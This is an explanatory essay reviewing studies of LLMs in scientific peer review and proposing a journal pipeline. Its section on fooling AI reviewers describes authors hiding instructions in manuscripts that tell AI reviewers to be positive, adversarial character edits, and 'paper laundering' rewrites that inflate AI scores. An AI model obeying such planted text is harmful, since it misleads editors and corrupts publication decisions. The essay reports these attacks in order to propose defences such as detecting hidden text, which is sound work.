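The best-designed study gave the model the smallest role. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

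Two copies of the model drafted suggestions. Other copies merged the two lists, removed inaccurate or petty suggestions and formatted the rest. Automatic tests then blocked any feedback that was still unsuitable. Only the reviewer and the organisers saw the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. Processing each review cost about 50 cents. The risk of anchoring was low because reviewers had already written their opinions and the model gave no verdict on the paper.

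In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which gave the authors a question they could usefully answer.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure leaves out 3,521 reviews that the researchers had assigned to receive feedback but that got none, mostly because the model found nothing to improve, so the comparison slightly overstates the system's effect. With those reviews included, reviewers updated at least 22.4%, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

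The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But the sample contained only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. The study also did not compare these reviews with ones revised without help, and a second draft is usually better than a first. Reviewers who updated their reviews lengthened them by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length sways people who judge reviews.

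The feedback made authors' replies in the later discussion 6% longer and reviewers' answers to them 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review assigned to receive feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback was meant to improve the discussion rather than to argue for or against a paper, according to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, so the lack of a clear effect on acceptance does not mean it failed.

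The trial did not measure whether reviews became more accurate. Nearly all of the system's feedback asked reviewers to be more specific, and a specific criticism can still be wrong. The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because it could do so only if it was certain of an error and quoted the passage that proved it.

### Adding an AI review to the human ones

AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave the model a larger role. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The senior members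 who decided which papers went forward could read it alongside the human reviews.

The system examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

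The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate human and AI reviews on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. The table gives the five criteria on which they led by the most and the three on which they scored lower.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 points better |
| Raising points that nobody had considered | 0.61 better |
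| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained that the AI reviews gave too much weight to minor points, were too long, misread some equations and tables, and showed a shallow understanding of particular fields.

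The survey had 5,834 responses, but only 2,009 were about AI reviews, so at most 9% of those reviews received a rating. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, which could have biased them in either direction.

Committee members thought the two kinds of review complemented each other. Almost half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. But only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether those changes improved any decisions.

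Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers in which an LLM had planted 783 errors. According to an LLM judge, the system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%. It did best on correctness errors, catching 76%, and worst on significance errors, catching 45%, which matches the main complaint in the survey. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left some of them out. The test does not show how many errors human reviewers would have caught.

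AI reviewers repeat one another more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two criticisms of the same paper made the same point 20.9% of the time when they came from different models, and 3.4% of the time when they came from different people. A second person is therefore more likely than a second model to raise something new, although a new point is useful only if it is sound.

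### Replacing the human reviewer

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case for replacement. It compares AI reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. The paid experts had more reason to be careful than the average unpaid reviewer, which makes the comparison harder for the AI.

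Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human experts and once with web search and a prompt written for the task. GPT-5.5 then compared pairs of AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in each area, such as methods, framing and sources. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

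Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87% (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 70% to 95%. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only three editors, but the result clearly favours the AI.

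### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that an AI did most of the judging. Using a judge from another company guards against a model favouring its own work, but models from different companies may still judge reviews by similar standards. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on 60 ICLR papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

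King and Worthington anticipated this problem, so they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, in a separate test, compared only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead both times, so polish or length probably doesn't explain the result. A shared view of which problems matter in a paper could still explain it, so the editors' verdicts matter more than their small number suggests.

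*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no sign that AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google favoured reviewers built on their own company's models. The judges only had to decide whether a review had identified a planted error, which depends little on taste. Earlier research found strong self-preference when models ranked whole medical answers. The audit compared AI reviewers only with one another, so it can't show whether AI judges prefer AI reviews to human ones.

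Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would, so they could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews. King and Worthington later gave the AI judge the full manuscripts, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). That answers the objection for the AI judge but not for the editors. The lower rate of incorrect claims is more persuasive, because checking whether a claim about a manuscript is true depends less on the judge's preferences than choosing the better review does.

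Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, credits the study with careful checks but reports further criticisms from other researchers. They object that nearly all of the papers were quantitative, that an LLM drew up the criteria for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The collection included some purely qualitative studies, but Erz thinks there were too few to support conclusions about such work.

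The study also doesn't test using AI and human reviews together, the arrangement that matters most to a journal with willing reviewers. It compares an AI review with a human one, but not with the two combined. Even if the AI review is better in every pair, the human one may contain an important point that the AI missed, as the AAAI-26 committee members thought human reviews often did.

### Why other comparisons disagree

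King and Worthington acknowledge that two other studies of journal manuscripts had opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews came from AI.

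The models and prompts may explain part of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. The *BMJ Open* comparison examined the individual points in each review, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of whole reviews. A clear, well-organised review can get a high rating even if it covers a narrower range of problems.

Authors also disagree about whether AI reviews are better than human ones. In a study Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but authors at AAAI-26 preferred AI reviews on most criteria. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not consider AI reviews better, while acknowledging the AAAI-26 survey result, which is a large exception.

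More importantly, Li notes that no study has followed AI reviews through an ordinary journal cycle, in which authors must answer every comment. At AAAI-26, authors didn't have to answer each point in the AI review. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper. At 20 minutes per reply, answering them all would take more than ten hours, even if few of the points mattered. Authors may therefore welcome a long list of suggestions when replies are optional but resent it when an editor requires them.

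King and Worthington's results support using AI reviews as advice to authors. However, they say that they did not measure how much the reviews improved the papers after revision, or what would happen to science if journals adopted AI reviewing widely.

### Using AI scores to decide what to publish

AI reviewers have done worse at recommending acceptance or rejection. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) tested six OpenAI models as reviewers of 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted almost two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

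That gap may exaggerate the problem. The models had no target acceptance rate, and the comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of everything the conference received. An organiser could also correct for generous scores by accepting only the highest-ranked papers, but only if the scores ranked papers sensibly.

Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had at least one of each. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time.

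This test favours people because most of the reviews at the conference were human and their scores helped determine the decisions. A paper's average human score probably also came from more reviews than its AI score, which makes it less noisy. The AI scores contained some information, but nobody has shown that they would pick better papers than a committee.

Baumann and colleagues also worry that if everyone uses the same few models, the biases those models share will not cancel out. In their experiment on 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. One phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, compared with fewer than 1% for the most common phrase in human reviews.

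Some of that similarity is unsurprising, because one model writing about many papers will repeat itself. A fairer comparison would be with one person writing about many papers. In the real conference reviews, AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled each other only slightly more than the other reviews did. But in the experiment, the pattern became stronger when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so it is not limited to standard phrases in the summaries.

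### How authors can fool an AI reviewer

Some scientists have put text in their manuscripts that a person would not see, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers in which they find it. Other researchers have raised the scores AI reviewers gave by changing selected words or characters in particular parts of a paper.

Authors can also raise AI scores without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. This process, which they call paper laundering, cost about 25 cents per paper and involved no new experiments or human checking. Across 60 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the average AI score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

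The rise in scores is modest, but it could matter to a paper near the acceptance threshold. The researchers accept that AI can improve clarity, which might justify higher scores, but most of the changes they found were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". Many of the larger changes added interpretations that the results did not support. The experiment measured only AI scores, so it does not show whether human reviewers would also have preferred the rewritten papers.

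Laundering is harder to police than hidden instructions because no current conference policy forbids it, and authors may openly disclose AI help with their writing. It also works on several models at once, whereas a trick that impresses one human reviewer may not impress another.

### A pipeline for a journal

A journal that publishes a few hundred papers a year could use AI for advice and checking while an editor still makes the decisions. The following arrangement draws on the studies above, but no journal has tested all of it together.

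1. **Offer authors an AI review before they submit.** The journal publishes a prompt, and authors use whatever advice they find helpful. The AAAI-26 survey and the Harvard comparison both suggest that many would. King and Worthington propose going further and requiring authors to submit an AI review with a letter about any points they dispute, as Turner explains. An optional review avoids making authors answer weak criticisms. It is still unknown whether papers improve as a result, and a public prompt also gives authors something to optimise for.

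2. **Check the file before any model reviews it.** Software can compare the text a reader sees with the text a model receives, which should expose many hidden instructions. A model can also check that the references exist. Baumann and colleagues consider tasks like this suitable for AI because people can quickly verify the answer. Neither check detects a laundered paper.

3. **Have two people review the paper before they see any AI review.** This protects their independent opinions from anchoring. The evidence for that risk comes from other kinds of judgement, so its size in peer review is uncertain. NeurIPS set up a more direct test in 2026. It randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from an LLM or with structured help, and senior members rated the reviews without knowing which was which.

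4. **Give reviewers AI feedback on their drafts.** This has the best evidence of any step, from the ICLR trial, and it costs little. Even Li, who wants expert reviews to be free of AI influence, suggests that journals consider it. The journal should check a sample of the revised reviews for accuracy, which the trial did not measure.

5. **Send a separate AI review to the editor, with no score.** The editor can ask for the five most serious problems, each with a quotation from the paper, and pass on only those that deserve an answer. This deals with the complaints about length and trivial points. Its cost is uncertain, since a shorter list may omit something important, as the AAAI-26 system did when it combined its stages into a final review. The prompt for this review should be private, though that gives only partial protection because laundering worked across several prompts and models.

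6. **Ask a specialist about serious errors that only the AI reports.** The specialist acts as the adjudicator, but can examine the single disputed claim instead of reviewing the whole paper. The journal should expect false alarms, because Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors in papers.

7. **Let an editor decide, and leave AI scores out of the decision.** Current evidence gives no reason to think that AI scores would improve on human ones, and authors can raise them cheaply. The editor should give authors reasons for the decision and hear appeals.

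A journal short of reviewers may prefer to replace one of the two people in the third step with the AI review. The Harvard comparison gives some support for this when the review is meant to advise authors. It is riskier when the review informs the editor's decision, because the editor loses a human opinion on novelty and importance, and respondents at AAAI-26 named judging these as the AI's main weakness. A cautious journal could begin with papers that have standard methods and easily checked claims.

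To test whether the AI review is worth having, the journal could withhold it from the editor for a random half of the papers. Experts who don't know which papers had an AI review would then look for serious errors in the final versions, and the journal would record how long authors spent on their replies. If 20% of papers without an AI review contained a serious error, the trial would need about 900 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. Few journals handle 1,800 papers a year, so several would have to run the trial together, or a large conference could run it in a single round.
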